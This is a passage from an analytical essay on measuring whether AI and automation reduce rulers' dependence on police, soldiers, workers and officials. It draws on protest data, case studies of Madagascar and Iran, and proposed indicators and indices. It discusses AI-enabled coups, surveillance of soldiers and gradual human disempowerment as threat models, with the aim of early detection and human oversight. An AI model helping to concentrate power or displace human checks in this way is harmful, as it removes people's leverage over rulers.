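| Succeeded | over 40% | up to 65% | over 40% | under 34% |
| Average peak participation, share of population | about 2% | 2.7% | lower than in the 1990s | 1.3% |
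| Had a violent fringe | 30–35% | 30–35% | 30–35% | over half |

Violent campaigns did even worse, with only 8% succeeding after 2010. People also started more nonviolent campaigns, 96 in the 2010s compared with 60 in the decade before, so the lower success rate doesn't mean that fewer governments fell. If a third of the 96 succeeded and half of the 60 did, there would be 32 successes in the 2010s and 30 in the decade before.

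The one-year limit also affects which protests count as successes. Serbia's student protests drew their largest crowd, roughly 300,000 people, in March 2025. Rudolfsen and Dahl (2026), in *Mass protests that led to regime change had their heyday*, count Serbia as a victory because President Aleksandar Vučić's side lost an election after nearly two years of protest. Under a strict one-year limit, Serbia would count as a failure, since the election came more than a year after the peak.

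The political scientist Alexei Anisin argues that the dataset omits failed nonviolent uprisings and misclassifies some that involved stones and burning cars, according to the encyclopedia entry *3.5% rule*. If about 300 nonviolent campaigns had ended by 2019 and researchers had missed another 60 that failed, the success rate would be about 43%, not 51%. Chenoweth and colleagues have since expanded the data and corrected errors. The data probably omit more failures from earlier decades, when fewer reporters could cover small, failed protests, so part of the recent decline in the success rate could reflect better records.

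### The 3.5 per cent finding

The best-known finding from this research is that no government had withstood a movement that brought 3.5% of the population onto the streets at its peak. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls this a tendency, not a law. Bahrain's 2011 uprising failed even though more than 6% of the population took part, and most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%.

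The figure is less certain than it seems because few movements have ever been that large. If 20 had passed the threshold and all had won, the true chance of success could still be as low as 86%, because at that rate 20 wins in a row would happen about one time in 20. Crowd size is also partly a result of success, since people join a movement once they think it is winning.

Bahrain's government survived the 2011 protests with very little automation. It had recruited many of its police from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen, and largely excluded the Shia majority from the security forces. In March 2011 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent about 1,500 soldiers and police to help. The rulers depended less on their own citizens because they relied on foreigners, who had fewer friends among the protesters.

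### The newest estimate

A success rate doesn't show how many governments would have fallen anyway. Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026), in *Only a Moment in Time?*, deal with this by comparing autocracies that had mass protests with autocracies that did not, from 1900 to 2019. They look for transitions to democracy, defined as a rise above 0.4 on an expert-rated index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. In simplified form, their model is:

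chance of a transition this year = f(θ × protest + other factors)

Here "protest" is 1 during a pro-democracy campaign of at least 1,000 people and for two years afterwards, and 0 otherwise. The other factors are income, population and how long the country has been an autocracy, and f converts the total into a probability. Most earlier studies assumed that θ, the strength of the link between protest and democracy, was the same in every year, but Dahl and colleagues let it vary. If θ is 1.1, protest triples the odds, so a country's chance of becoming a democracy in a given year would rise from 2% to almost 6%. If θ is zero, the chance stays at 2%.

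A clear positive effect of protest on transitions to democracy appears only from the early 1980s to about 2014, with a peak just before 2000. For most of the twentieth century before that, protest had no detectable effect on these transitions, although it did make rulers more likely to fall. Ethiopia's 1974 revolution, for instance, replaced an emperor with a military dictatorship. Since about 2010, the link between protest and rulers losing office has become statistically indistinguishable from zero.

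This result is more robust than a list of success rates, but some doubt remains. Dahl and colleagues had to turn more than 20 randomly chosen successes from the peak period into failures before the peak flattened noticeably. Turning about 10 failures into successes would have removed much of the fall after 2010. Finding no detectable effect also doesn't rule out a modest one.

Rudolfsen and Dahl, two of the study's four authors, say they don't know whether the link has remained weak since 2019. They mention later victories in Bangladesh, Serbia, South Korea, Senegal and Malawi. In Bangladesh, the generals reportedly decided in August 2024 that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the next day.

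### Why protests began to fail more often

Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements, starting with smaller crowds. Average peak participation halved between the 1990s and the 2010s, and larger movements are more likely to win over soldiers and businesspeople. But Dahl and colleagues found that average campaign size fell during the years when protest worked best and rose again after 2010. The two findings may be compatible, because Dahl and colleagues sorted campaigns into six brackets by number of participants, and the top bracket starts at one million. In a country of 100 million people, a campaign that shrank from 2.7% of the population to 1.3% would stay in the top bracket. Even so, crowds were large before 1980, when protest rarely brought democracy.

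Reliance on street marches is a plausible cause of the decline, but there is little direct evidence for or against it. People can use social media to gather a crowd quickly, without the organisation that a general strike requires, and Chenoweth argues that recent movements have neglected strikes and mass civil disobedience. Dahl and colleagues found that coordination by identifiable leaders or organisations became more common after 2010, which counts against the idea that leaderless movements explain the decline. Their data can't show whether those leaders organised strikes or only rallies.

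Violent fringes have become more common too, and they give the police a reason to attack everyone. *Updating Nonviolent Campaigns*, which uses a later version of Chenoweth's data, also finds more incidental violence, and finds that campaigns' success began to fall in 2001. But the violence may be partly a symptom, since governments sometimes plant provocateurs and people may turn to violence after peaceful protest has failed.

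Governments may also have learned from the rulers who fell. Waging Nonviolence (2017) summarises Chenoweth's earlier account, in which governments shore up the loyalty of elites, infiltrate and divide the opposition, and strengthen their claim to legitimacy. The trend in their use of force depends on the measure. Peace Science Digest reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006. Dahl and colleagues found that physical repression in autocracies with campaigns fell from 0.63 in the 1980s to 0.45 in the 2010s, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a government shoots five people, the first measure counts its response as lethal, but the shooting may hardly change the second, which rates a whole country rather than its response to one protest.

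Dahl and colleagues find it most promising to explain the pattern by the unusual reasons elites had to accept democracy between the 1980s and the early 2010s. The Cold War was ending, foreign patrons were less willing to protect dictators, and aid sometimes depended on reform. Later, Western governments prioritized fighting terrorism, and China offered money without asking for elections. This would account for both the weak effect before 1980 and the recent decline, which explanations based on social media cannot. Dahl and colleagues haven't formally tested this explanation, though.

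Digital surveillance is the explanation closest to the worry about AI, but cross-country studies have hardly measured it. Dahl and colleagues measured government control over civil society organisations, but refusing to register a charity is very different from tracking telephones. The best evidence is still *AI-tocracy*, the study of China discussed earlier, which concerns local unrest and not attempts to remove the national government.

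AI cannot be the original cause of the decline, because protest was already becoming less effective in the early 2000s and facial recognition became good enough for wide police use only in the mid-2010s. AI could have made the later part of the decline worse. It might also have prevented some uprisings from starting, which success rates would not show. Both main datasets end in 2019, so they cannot show the effects of AI systems that governments have bought since.

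Falling protest success rates would not prove that rulers need people less, either. A president who survives because his police obey him depends on them as much as ever, and they may have gained leverage even though the protesters have lost it. Dahl and colleagues suggest that rulers have become better at rewarding loyalty and watching potential challengers. AI could help with the watching by monitoring soldiers' messages for signs of a mutiny. Officers who can't safely discuss refusing an order are less likely to refuse it together, even if no robot can do their job.

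### Madagascar, 2025

Protests over water and power cuts began in Madagascar on 25 September 2025 and grew into a movement against President Andry Rajoelina. Young people organised much of the movement online. The United Nations said at least 22 people died in the first days. Rajoelina said 12 people had died and called all of them "looters and vandals", according to TRT World's *Madagascar's cornered president defies calls to resign*.

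On 11 October soldiers from a unit called CAPSAT released a video urging soldiers, gendarmes and police to "refuse to be paid to shoot our friends, our brothers and sisters", as Observador's *Militares em Madagáscar apelam à desobediência e recusam disparar contra manifestantes* (2025) reported. They also asked the guards at the presidential palaces to leave their posts, and troops at the international airport to stop all flights. The armed forces minister replied by asking for dialogue. Press reports call CAPSAT an elite unit, although its full name describes it as a corps for personnel and administrative and technical services. It led the mutiny that helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009.

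That afternoon, gendarmes were still blocking the capital's main protest square. CAPSAT soldiers drove into the city in two armoured vehicles and opened the way to the square, according to allAfrica's *Un an après, le basculement du 11 octobre 2025 divise encore* (2026). Some police left when the soldiers arrived, but others evidently followed orders for longer. CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, said security forces had shot at his men and killed one, according to Dakaractu's *Des soldats malgaches rejoignent les milliers de manifestants à Antananarivo*.

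The rest of the army yielded to the mutineers within a day. TRT World's *Madagascar endorses 'new army chief' backed by 'mutinying unit' siding with protesters* reports that on 12 October the minister accepted the mutineers' choice of army chief, saying "I give him my blessing". Rajoelina left the country that day, reportedly on a French military aircraft. Parliament voted to remove him on 14 October, the army took power, and Randrianirina became president on 17 October.

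The crowd on the decisive day numbered several thousand. Even 10,000 people would have been 0.03% of Madagascar's 31 million, while the 3.5% threshold would have required more than a million. People also protested in other towns and on other days, but the movement seems to have won with a small fraction of that threshold because part of the army changed sides. The government did not replace the lost loyalty with machines. Technology was most useful to the rebels, whose video spread quickly on social media.

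The government fell, so this was a success by Chenoweth's definition, but it isn't one yet by the standard of *Only a Moment in Time?*, because a colonel replaced an elected president. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, argue that a coup's effect on democracy depends partly on whether people have mobilised, which gives some hope. But a year later the protest movement had split, and one activist told allAfrica that he regretted not seeking a post from which he could influence the transition.

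### Iran, 2025–26

Iran's protests began on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops over the collapse of the currency. The protests spread to every province and peaked on 8 and 9 January 2026. Nobody has a reliable count of the participants, partly because the government cut off the internet on 8 January, but the crowds were far larger than Madagascar's.

On 3 January Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said publicly that officials should talk to protesters but that rioters had to be put in their place. The *New York Times* later reported, citing unnamed Iranian officials, that on 9 January he told his security chiefs to crush the protests by any means necessary. The Revolutionary Guard, its volunteer militia the Basij, and the police carried this out with live ammunition. The government admitted 3,117 deaths, including members of the security forces, while HRANA,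 a US-based human rights group, had confirmed about 7,000 by February. Exile groups described individual soldiers who refused to shoot, but no unit is known to have changed sides.

Machines helped the government isolate and find people. The internet shutdown made it harder for protesters to coordinate or send out videos, and witnesses described drones over the crowds. UN investigators had reported in March 2025 that Iran was using drones and facial recognition to enforce its headscarf law. But people with guns cleared the streets. If the Guard and the Basij had stayed at home, the cameras could not have stopped the crowd from taking over the ministries.

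| | Madagascar | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Largest crowds | several thousand in the capital | unknown, but much larger |
| Reported deaths | 12 (president), at least 22 (UN) | 3,117 (government), about 7,000 (HRANA) |
| Obeyed the government | gendarmes and some police | Revolutionary Guard, Basij and police |
| Refused or changed sides | CAPSAT, then the army's leadership | no known unit |
| Main use of machines | rebels spread a video | internet shutdown, drones, cameras |
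| Effect on the ruler | fled after 17 days | protests did not remove him |

An American and Israeli air strike killed Khamenei seven weeks after the crackdown, so nobody can know how long his victory over the protesters would have lasted.

Comparing two countries this different can't isolate the effect of technology, and the history of Iran's forces offers a simpler explanation for their loyalty. In February 1979 the shah's army declared itself neutral and his government collapsed. The new rulers didn't trust that army, so they created the Revolutionary Guard, chose its members partly for their beliefs and later let it acquire large business interests. More broadly, Chin, Song and Wright (2023), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, find that security forces tied personally to a dictator are more likely to repress protests. Recruitment, pay and fear can make defection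 less likely, and rulers used them long before AI.

### Refusals, and the number of officers a crowd requires

The outcome of a protest depends on too many things to show how much a ruler relies on his forces. A more direct measure would be:

refusal rate = units that refuse an order to use force ÷ units that receive one

Data on the loyalty of security forces are very hard to collect. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset, but the data end in 2013, just as protest was losing its effect. A soldier who stays in his barracks helps a movement less than one who brings it a tank, and a single category for "defection" hides this difference. This may be one reason why the evidence that nonviolent protest encourages defection is "limited and mixed", as *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino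 and Gates, 2026) describes it.

A low refusal rate can also mislead because commanders avoid giving orders that they expect people to refuse. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. About 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting for them, but local leaders called off the operation when the crowd proved too large and leaders in Berlin gave no clear instruction. Most of those men never had to decide whether to shoot, so the official refusal rate would have been close to zero even though the government lost control of the streets that day.

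Refusals sometimes make no difference. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership replaced him and brought in troops from several regions, and in June they killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Xu's refusal barely hindered the government because it could find another general within days.

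The second measure is how many officers a government needs for a crowd of a given size. On one Saturday in December 2018, France deployed 89,000 police and gendarmes, and the interior ministry counted about 136,000 yellow-vest protesters, or roughly 650 officers for every 1,000 protesters. Leipzig had about 115 per 1,000 protesters, evidently too few for a government unsure whether it was willing to massacre them.

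Combining this ratio with the size of the force shows how much disloyalty a ruler could survive:

share that can refuse = 1 − (officers needed ÷ officers available)

An invented government faces 100,000 protesters and can respond in different ways.

| Invented government | At first | Recruits foreigners | Buys drones and cameras | Allows live fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers available | 20,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
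| Officers needed per 1,000 protesters | 100 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Officers needed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that can refuse | 50% | 67% | 80% | 90% |

A government might at first need at least half of its officers to obey in order to survive. Drones and cameras could reduce that share to a fifth, even without completely replacing any officer. This reduction is the change to watch for, because it could happen long before a machine can disperse a crowd by itself.

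The last column is the main source of noise. A few hundred officers with rifles can scatter a crowd that would take thousands with shields and handcuffs, so the number of officers per protester can fall because a government has become more brutal rather than because it has better machines. More officers would probably refuse an order to shoot, however, which could cancel the advantage. Observers should therefore read the ratio alongside deaths and injuries. If a government needs far fewer officers than it did five years earlier, and kills and injures no more people, technology is a more likely explanation.

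The strongest sign would be a government containing a mass protest after most of its police and soldiers had refused to help. This does not seem to have happened yet. Machines that could do it exist only in primitive forms, such as the remotely operated drones that Israeli forces used in 2018 to drop tear gas on Palestinians protesting at the Gaza border.

### Disputed crowds and quiet refusals

Organisers want a crowd to look large, and governments usually want it to look small. In Hong Kong, a city of 7.5 million, organisers claimed almost 2 million people marched on 16 June 2019, while the police said 338,000 at the peak. Two weeks later, researchers independently counted another march using cameras and AI, with samples checked by hand. They estimated 265,000 marchers, compared with the organisers' 550,000 and the police's 190,000. Both the organisers and the police were wrong in the direction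 that suited them, but the police were much closer.

The 3.5% finding has given organisers another reason to use high estimates of turnout. The Connector's *Why the 3.5% Rule is the Wrong Metric for The Defiance* describes American activists treating it as a target for their "No Kings" protests against President Trump. Estimated turnout rose from 5 million in June 2025 to perhaps 7 million that October and a claimed 8 million in March 2026. The threshold is about 12 million. A movement that reaches it with a pleasant Saturday event may not have the strength that the same level of turnout indicated in the original data, where large crowds often came with strikes, organisation and personal risk.

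Persuasion calls such events "festival protests" and argues that they achieve next to nothing. Chenoweth is less dismissive in Krugman (2025), *Talking With Erica Chenoweth*, and points out that even one day of protest can shift turnout slightly, which can decide a close American election. But this effect works through voting, so it is little guide to what would happen if a president ignored the result.

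Some governments allow protests because they find them useful. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen has argued that China's leaders tolerate small local protests partly because the protests expose corrupt officials. Many protests also don't threaten the government. Of 57 countries with significant protests over a year, only seven had protesters who wanted to change the regime, according to NDTV's *Reform Or Regime Change?* (2026). A rise in the number of protests, or in the number a government survives, is therefore weak evidence of how much that government depends on the police.

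Refusals are easier to hide than crowds. An officer can report sick, arrive late or fire over people's heads, and neither he nor his commander has much reason to mention it afterwards. China tried General Xu in secret, and the recording of his trial became public only in November 2025, more than 35 years after he refused. Public loyalty can also conceal private opposition. Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy* found that people comply with autocrats for ordinary reasons, such as protecting their careers or safety, and may stop once they see others doing so. An exiled opposition, by contrast, may announce defections that never happened in the hope of causing real ones.

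Rulers' precautions are harder to fake. A government that brings in troops from distant provinces, confiscates soldiers' phones or suddenly raises police pay is probably worried that its forces will refuse orders, whatever it says in public. In March 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police.

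## How the six signals compare

The lead times in this table are rough judgements, because nobody has tracked any of these signals from its first change to a lasting loss of human leverage.

| Signal | What it measures | Likely lead time | Main source of noise | Who gains by misstating automation or loyalty | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per employee at AI companies | Sales per person on the payroll | Unclear, because it can rise while staff become harder to replace | Prices, outsourcing and spending on computing | Companies overstate automation to investors | Which teams could stop the service, and how long it would take to replace them |
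| Drones and robots in armed forces | Machines bought or missions completed | Years for a whole army, perhaps months for a few units in a capital | Disposable drones and shortages of soldiers | Governments overstate autonomy to enemies and understate it before using force at home | How many people must agree before a machine uses force |
| Automated policing | Cameras, drones and actions begun by a machine | Years for finding suspects, very little for physical enforcement | Minor fines, grants and unfilled posts | Vendors overstate automation, and police worried about public opinion understate it | Arrests and dispersals without an officer present |
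| Automated casework | Decisions made by software | Months or years | Minor penalties and nominal human review | Agencies overstate automation when promising savings and understate it in court | Share of serious adverse decisions that no official could refuse |
| Strikes | Stoppages and workers involved | Little or none | Labour law, union membership and the job market | Employers overstate automation in wage talks, and unions understate it | Output maintained and replacement time |
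| Mass protest | How often campaigns succeed | Little or none | Crowd size, splits in the elite and foreign support | Rulers overstate their forces' loyalty, and exiled opponents understate it | Officers needed per 1,000 protesters, read alongside deaths and injuries |

The signals that change early are mostly weak evidence. A police force buys cameras, and a ministry installs software, long before anyone learns whether either could manage without its staff. Strikes and defections test that, but if a union learns during a strike that its members are dispensable, it is too late. Casework comes closest to being both early and informative. It would have given an early warning about Robodebt, and agencies' software probably holds most of the data already.

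### Who exaggerates and who hides

Companies usually gain by looking more automated than they are, whether they are seeking investment or bargaining with a union. Outsiders can check total sales or staff numbers, but a company has more freedom in choosing the categories it reports. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, a news digest by a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author, recommends some suspicion of all AI companies' reports on how people use their products. In an OpenAI report, for example, "self-expression" covered both personal reflection and role-playing games. Anthropic's index of automated research similarly depends on what the company counts as "leading" a task.

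Governments have reasons to overstate or understate how much they have automated. In September 2025 Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister, hoping it would gradually take over public procurement and so reduce corruption. According to the same digest, Diella had until then been a chatbot that helped citizens use online services, so Albania was advertising automation it had not yet achieved. The Pentagon, by contrast, declined to say which autonomous weapons it had reviewed.

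Evidence is easier to judge when we know what its source would like others to believe. Human Services had good reason to think well of averaging, so its own 2014 finding that over 95% of averaged debts were wrong deserves more trust than a critic's estimate would. A company selling shares also speaks against its interest when it admits that it depends on a few researchers, but this is weaker evidence because lawyers put a similar sentence in nearly every prospectus.

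### What a second signal adds

When several signals move at once, it is tempting to treat each as fresh confirmation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows when this is justified:

new odds = old odds × (how often the signal appears in true cases ÷ how often it appears in false ones)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a particular government could stay in power if most of its police refused to work, and its police recruitment then falls sharply. Such a fall would happen in 70% of countries whose government could survive a refusal, but also in 40% of the others, because budgets shrink and posts go unfilled. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with 1,000 such governments.

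| Invented evidence | Could survive a refusal | Could not | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One signal | 70 | 360 | 16% |
| A second, independent signal of equal strength | 49 | 144 | 25% |
| A second signal that repeats the first | 70 | 360 | 16% |
| Six independent signals of equal strength | 12 | 4 | 76% |
| One better signal, with false alarms in only 10% of cases | 70 | 90 | 44% |

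Two signals are independent here if, among governments of the same kind, seeing one doesn't make the other more likely. A ministry's press release and a newspaper story based on it are completely dependent, so the story adds no evidence. Most pairs of signals are partly dependent. If a second signal follows the first in 90% of true cases and 80% of false ones, seeing it raises the probability only from 16% to 18%.

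A single measure with few false alarms is more useful than three weak ones, which together would reach only 37%. This is a good reason to fund one proper continuity test before building a dashboard of cheap statistics.

The absence of a signal is also evidence, as long as nobody can suppress the signal. In the example, if recruitment does not fall, the probability drops from 10% to about 5%. But a government that hid its automation could make the signal appear in only 40% of true cases instead of 70%, the same rate as in false ones. An observer could then learn nothing from whether recruitment fell.

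The calculation also requires every signal to bear on the same claim. Ukrainian supply robots and Rotterdam's driverless port vehicles, for example, aren't evidence about the same government. Adding up the six signals across the world therefore wouldn't give the probability of any particular claim.

### Which of the six share a cause

A recession could move three of the signals even if machines replaced no one. Companies cut staff faster than they lose sales, which raises revenue per employee. Public offices lose part of their budgets and have fewer officials per case. Strikes become rare, as they did in the United States in 2009. An observer who treated these as three independent warnings would be much more alarmed than the evidence justified.

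A shortage of recruits can also lead both armies and police forces to use more machines, as it probably has in Ukraine and Montgomery County.

Policing and protest overlap most. If cameras help police arrest organisers before a march, the cameras count in the figures for automated policing and their effect counts again as a failed protest. Policing and casework can also move together when a government links its databases. *From Democracies to Autocracies* lists mass data integration and the use of administrative and military infrastructure among the features that recurred under different kinds of regime, and notes that these systems were not necessarily accurate or advanced. Connecting a benefits register to a police database could therefore change both signals without any progress in AI.

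Better AI models are another kind of shared cause, since they could actually reduce dependence on people in offices, companies and armies at the same time. But they may only have increased the amount of software in all three. If the six signals behave like three independent ones, which seems generous, the probability in the example falls from 76% to 37%.

The most useful second signal is therefore one whose errors have different causes. Purchasing records pair well with the results of actual stoppages, because a recession may lead a port to dismiss dockers but doesn't enable it to run its cranes without them.

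### Averages, minimums and a single institution

Anyone who wants a single score for a whole country has to decide how to combine the scores for its functions. Suppose each function's score is the share of its work that would continue for a month if the people who do it refused. Here are three invented countries.

| Share of work that would continue | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
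| Armed units in the capital | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| Rest of the army | 50% | 90% | 5% |
| Police | 50% | 90% | 5% |
| Public offices | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Ports and power stations | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| Average | 50% | 73% | 25% |
| Minimum | 50% | 5% | 5% |

Country B's ruler depends least on people by the average score, but the average hides the power of dockers and power engineers, who could still stop the country within days. Using the minimum score instead counts this power as a veto, so B scores the same as C, and A's ruler looks the most independent of the three.

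The minimum also has weaknesses. It treats a function as a veto even if the ruler could outlast the workers by using stockpiles or importing electricity. It also depends on which functions are on the list. Adding museum guards, whose work would stop entirely, would permanently set every country's score to zero, so a government that wanted to look dependent on its people would have a reason to suggest it.

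If controlling one institution is enough to take power, the average and the minimum both fail badly as measures. Country C has the lowest average and shares the lowest minimum, yet a plotter there could use the armed units in the capital with almost no human help. Forethought's warning about a few battalions applies to countries like C.

It would make more sense to list the routes by which someone could take or keep power. A ruler needs every function on a given route, so the lowest score on it is the one that counts. He needs only one route to work, so the highest of those results is the country's score:

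independence from people = the highest, across all routes, of the lowest score on each route

With two routes, seizing the capital and governing the whole country, A scores 50%, B 90% and C 95%, the reverse of their order under the minimum.

The figure for C is still too high, because other forces could intervene, as loyal troops did in Turkey in 2016. Taking the capital would not give a plotter full control, either. Hadshar notes that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, not even the most powerful government, and that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. A plotter who seized the palace in Country C might still need the dockers within days, but he would be negotiating with them while in control of the palace and armed robots.

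In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) report figures on AI adoption, investment, robots, electricity and jobs separately because a single total could hide the differences between them. They also separate observed facts from projections. Their data can't show how much work people have fully handed over to machines, and they say that comparable worldwide data on matters such as human overrides don't yet exist.

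### Three attempts at measurement

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes an index of power among the groups that shape AI, starting with the technology sector, governments, universities and civil society. The index would have six entries for each group's influence over another: the first group's resources, the ways it can use them, which of the other group's actions it can affect, by how much, and the burden of that influence on each of the two groups. Four groups have 12 such one-way relations, which makes 72 entries before anyone divides the groups further.

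Experts would choose the indicators using the Delphi method, in which they answer several rounds of questions anonymously and revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone else's. The paper covers only the first of the ten steps that an OECD handbook recommends for building an index, so it gives no scores.

Kim and colleagues are right not to reduce power to a single number, but their index leaves out most of the relationships that matter for the refusal test. It treats government as a single group, so it couldn't show that a president no longer needed his police. It also counts workers only as part of the public. Experts could fix this by adding groups, which the paper allows.

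More fundamentally, the index covers only power that someone exercises. It excludes "dispositional power", the ability an actor has whether or not they use it. Leverage is mostly unused ability, as the American dockers' long record without a coast-wide strike suggests.

*Tracking AI Influence* is a website for collecting indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems, and news about gradual disempowerment. Its introduction mentions AI taking over roles in work, creativity, governance, companionship and decision-making, but doesn't mention armies or police, where a loss of human cooperation could matter soonest. It also doesn't mention any test of what would happen if people refused to cooperate.

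Influence is also different from independence from people. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on an online forum, points out that many proposed measures can't distinguish uses of AI that give people power from uses that take it away. For example, if everyone has AI write their code, they might be better able to do what they want. The post suggests also interviewing the people concerned and testing human overseers with planted errors. One reader replied that such tests miss offices that notice a failure but respond slowly, or don't respond at all because they fear liability.

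Moon and Boudreaux (2026) take a more mathematical approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a paper from the American research institute RAND. They analyse decisions by identifying which groups could settle a matter if their members agreed. They call these groups decisive coalitions, and a coalition is minimal if it needs every member. On a board of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, which makes ten in total. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten is entirely human. If they take a third seat, they can outvote the people on everything.

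Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking which coalitions are decisive, how small they are and who belongs to them. The process they describe ends with one minimal coalition deciding every question. Their model also covers AI that has no vote but selects the options people see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess such effects when a new model comes out. Override rates would need to be read alongside error rates, as in casework.

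This approach measures who makes decisions, while the refusal test concerns who carries them out. A complete measure would cover both. An absolute monarch, for example, makes every decision alone, so by this approach he has already reached RAND's end state, yet he may need 100,000 soldiers and clerks to carry his decisions out.

It also matters where people get their opinions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot users can lose control of their own judgements, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. An officer in such a team counts as someone who could refuse an order, but he probably won't refuse if he asks an AI system whether the order is legal and his commander controls that system.

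### Government revenue from wages

Another candidate is the share of government revenue that comes from taxing wages. Hadshar argues that a government would lose its selfish reason to look after its citizens if AI companies supplied nearly all its revenue. Korinek and Lockwood warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) that machines able to do almost all valuable work could gradually erode the two main things governments tax, people's wages and spending.

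The data on tax revenue are unusually good because the OECD, whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, publishes comparable figures going back to 1965. According to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), income taxes supplied 36.4% of the average member's tax revenue in 2023, with 11.9 points coming from companies and about 24.5 from individuals. Social security contributions, mostly charged on wages, supplied roughly another quarter. So close to half of tax revenue comes from taxes paid mainly on wages. The share from wages alone is lower because individuals also pay income tax on pensions, dividends and capital gains. A special chapter of the same edition separates these kinds of income.

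The share can change for many reasons besides automation. Corporate tax revenue fell by 2.2% of GDP in Norway and 1.1% in Korea in 2024, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024*. Falls like these make a government look more dependent on wages even though nothing has changed for its workers. The boom in memory chips could have the opposite effect in Korea by raising Samsung's profits and tax bill.

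The combined share of tax revenue from individual income and social insurance taxes also began a long decline well before modern AI. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, finds that between 1990 and the early 2020s, individual income tax fell by 6.3 percentage points as a share of the average OECD country's tax revenue, while social insurance taxes rose by 1.9, a net fall of 4.4 points. Part of the change may reflect the new countries that joined the OECD during this period.

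Governments can also hide a shrinking wage bill by taxing it more heavily. In this invented economy, total income is 100.

| | At first | Labour's share falls | Government raises the wage tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 57 | 52 | 52 |
| Profits | 43 | 48 | 48 |
| Tax on wages | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of revenue from wages | 67% | 62% | 65% |

The higher rate cancels more than half of the fall. Rates have been rising. The OECD (2025) reports that revenue from personal income tax rose in 28 of 36 countries in 2024 as governments increased effective tax rates on labour. The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026) reports that the tax burden on an average single worker was 35.1% of employment costs in 2025, the highest since 2016. On these figures, governments don't yet seem to be losing interest in wage earners.

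ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes taxing the use of AI, thinks the worry about tax revenue is overblown. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) calculates that labour's share of American income would have to drop from 57% to 52% in a single year before tax revenue fell. The share would have to fall to about 21% for the tax base to keep weakening over a decade. In an earlier article, ITIF notes that labour's share has fallen by an average of only 0.1% a year over the past 73 years.

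This is a reasonable answer to whether governments will run out of money, but dependence is about where the money comes from. Suppose an economy doubles in size while labour's share falls from 57% to 40%. Total wages still rise by 40%, and the government collects more from them, but they make up a smaller part of its revenue. This is the case that worries Hadshar, and ITIF's model would not show it as a problem.

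A lower share also doesn't prove that citizens have lost their influence. Norway is again the counterexample, since oil funds about a quarter of its government spending, according to *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*. A government could also replace wage taxes with taxes on spending, which Korinek and Lockwood think could become its main source of revenue if AI displaces workers. It would then depend on people as customers, but only if they had money of their own. If the government pays someone $100 in benefits and collects $20 in tax when he spends it, it has still paid out $80 more than it collected.

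Wage-tax dependence is worth tracking as a slow check on gradual displacement. It would not warn of a coup, because 500 robots seizing the presidential palace wouldn't affect it. Even for gradual displacement, the data arrive late. In December 2025, the latest year with final OECD figures for every member was 2023.

### If there is no time to notice

An early sign is no help if the change takes a few months or happens in secret. Suppose the share of police work that could continue without officers starts at 5% and doubles every four months. It would reach 80% after 16 months. An annual survey would find 5% at the start and 40% a year later. If statisticians took a year to publish, the 40% figure would appear eight months after the true share reached 80%.

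*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that countries or companies with the best technology could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, and it lists military seizures of power among the ways AI could concentrate power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might give up authority over military systems before anyone detects the decline. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), no real-time indicators exist to warn of rapid gains in AI capability. The companies building the systems are best placed to produce such indicators, but they might also have something to hide.

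Some records should change before dependence does, particularly where machines have to do physical work. Anyone can copy software in seconds, but armed robots need factories, batteries, spare parts and storage space. For years, outsiders could follow Chinese police forces' use of facial recognition through purchasing contracts. Training records may be even more revealing. An army that buys more drones while closing its pilot schools probably expects the drones to fly themselves.

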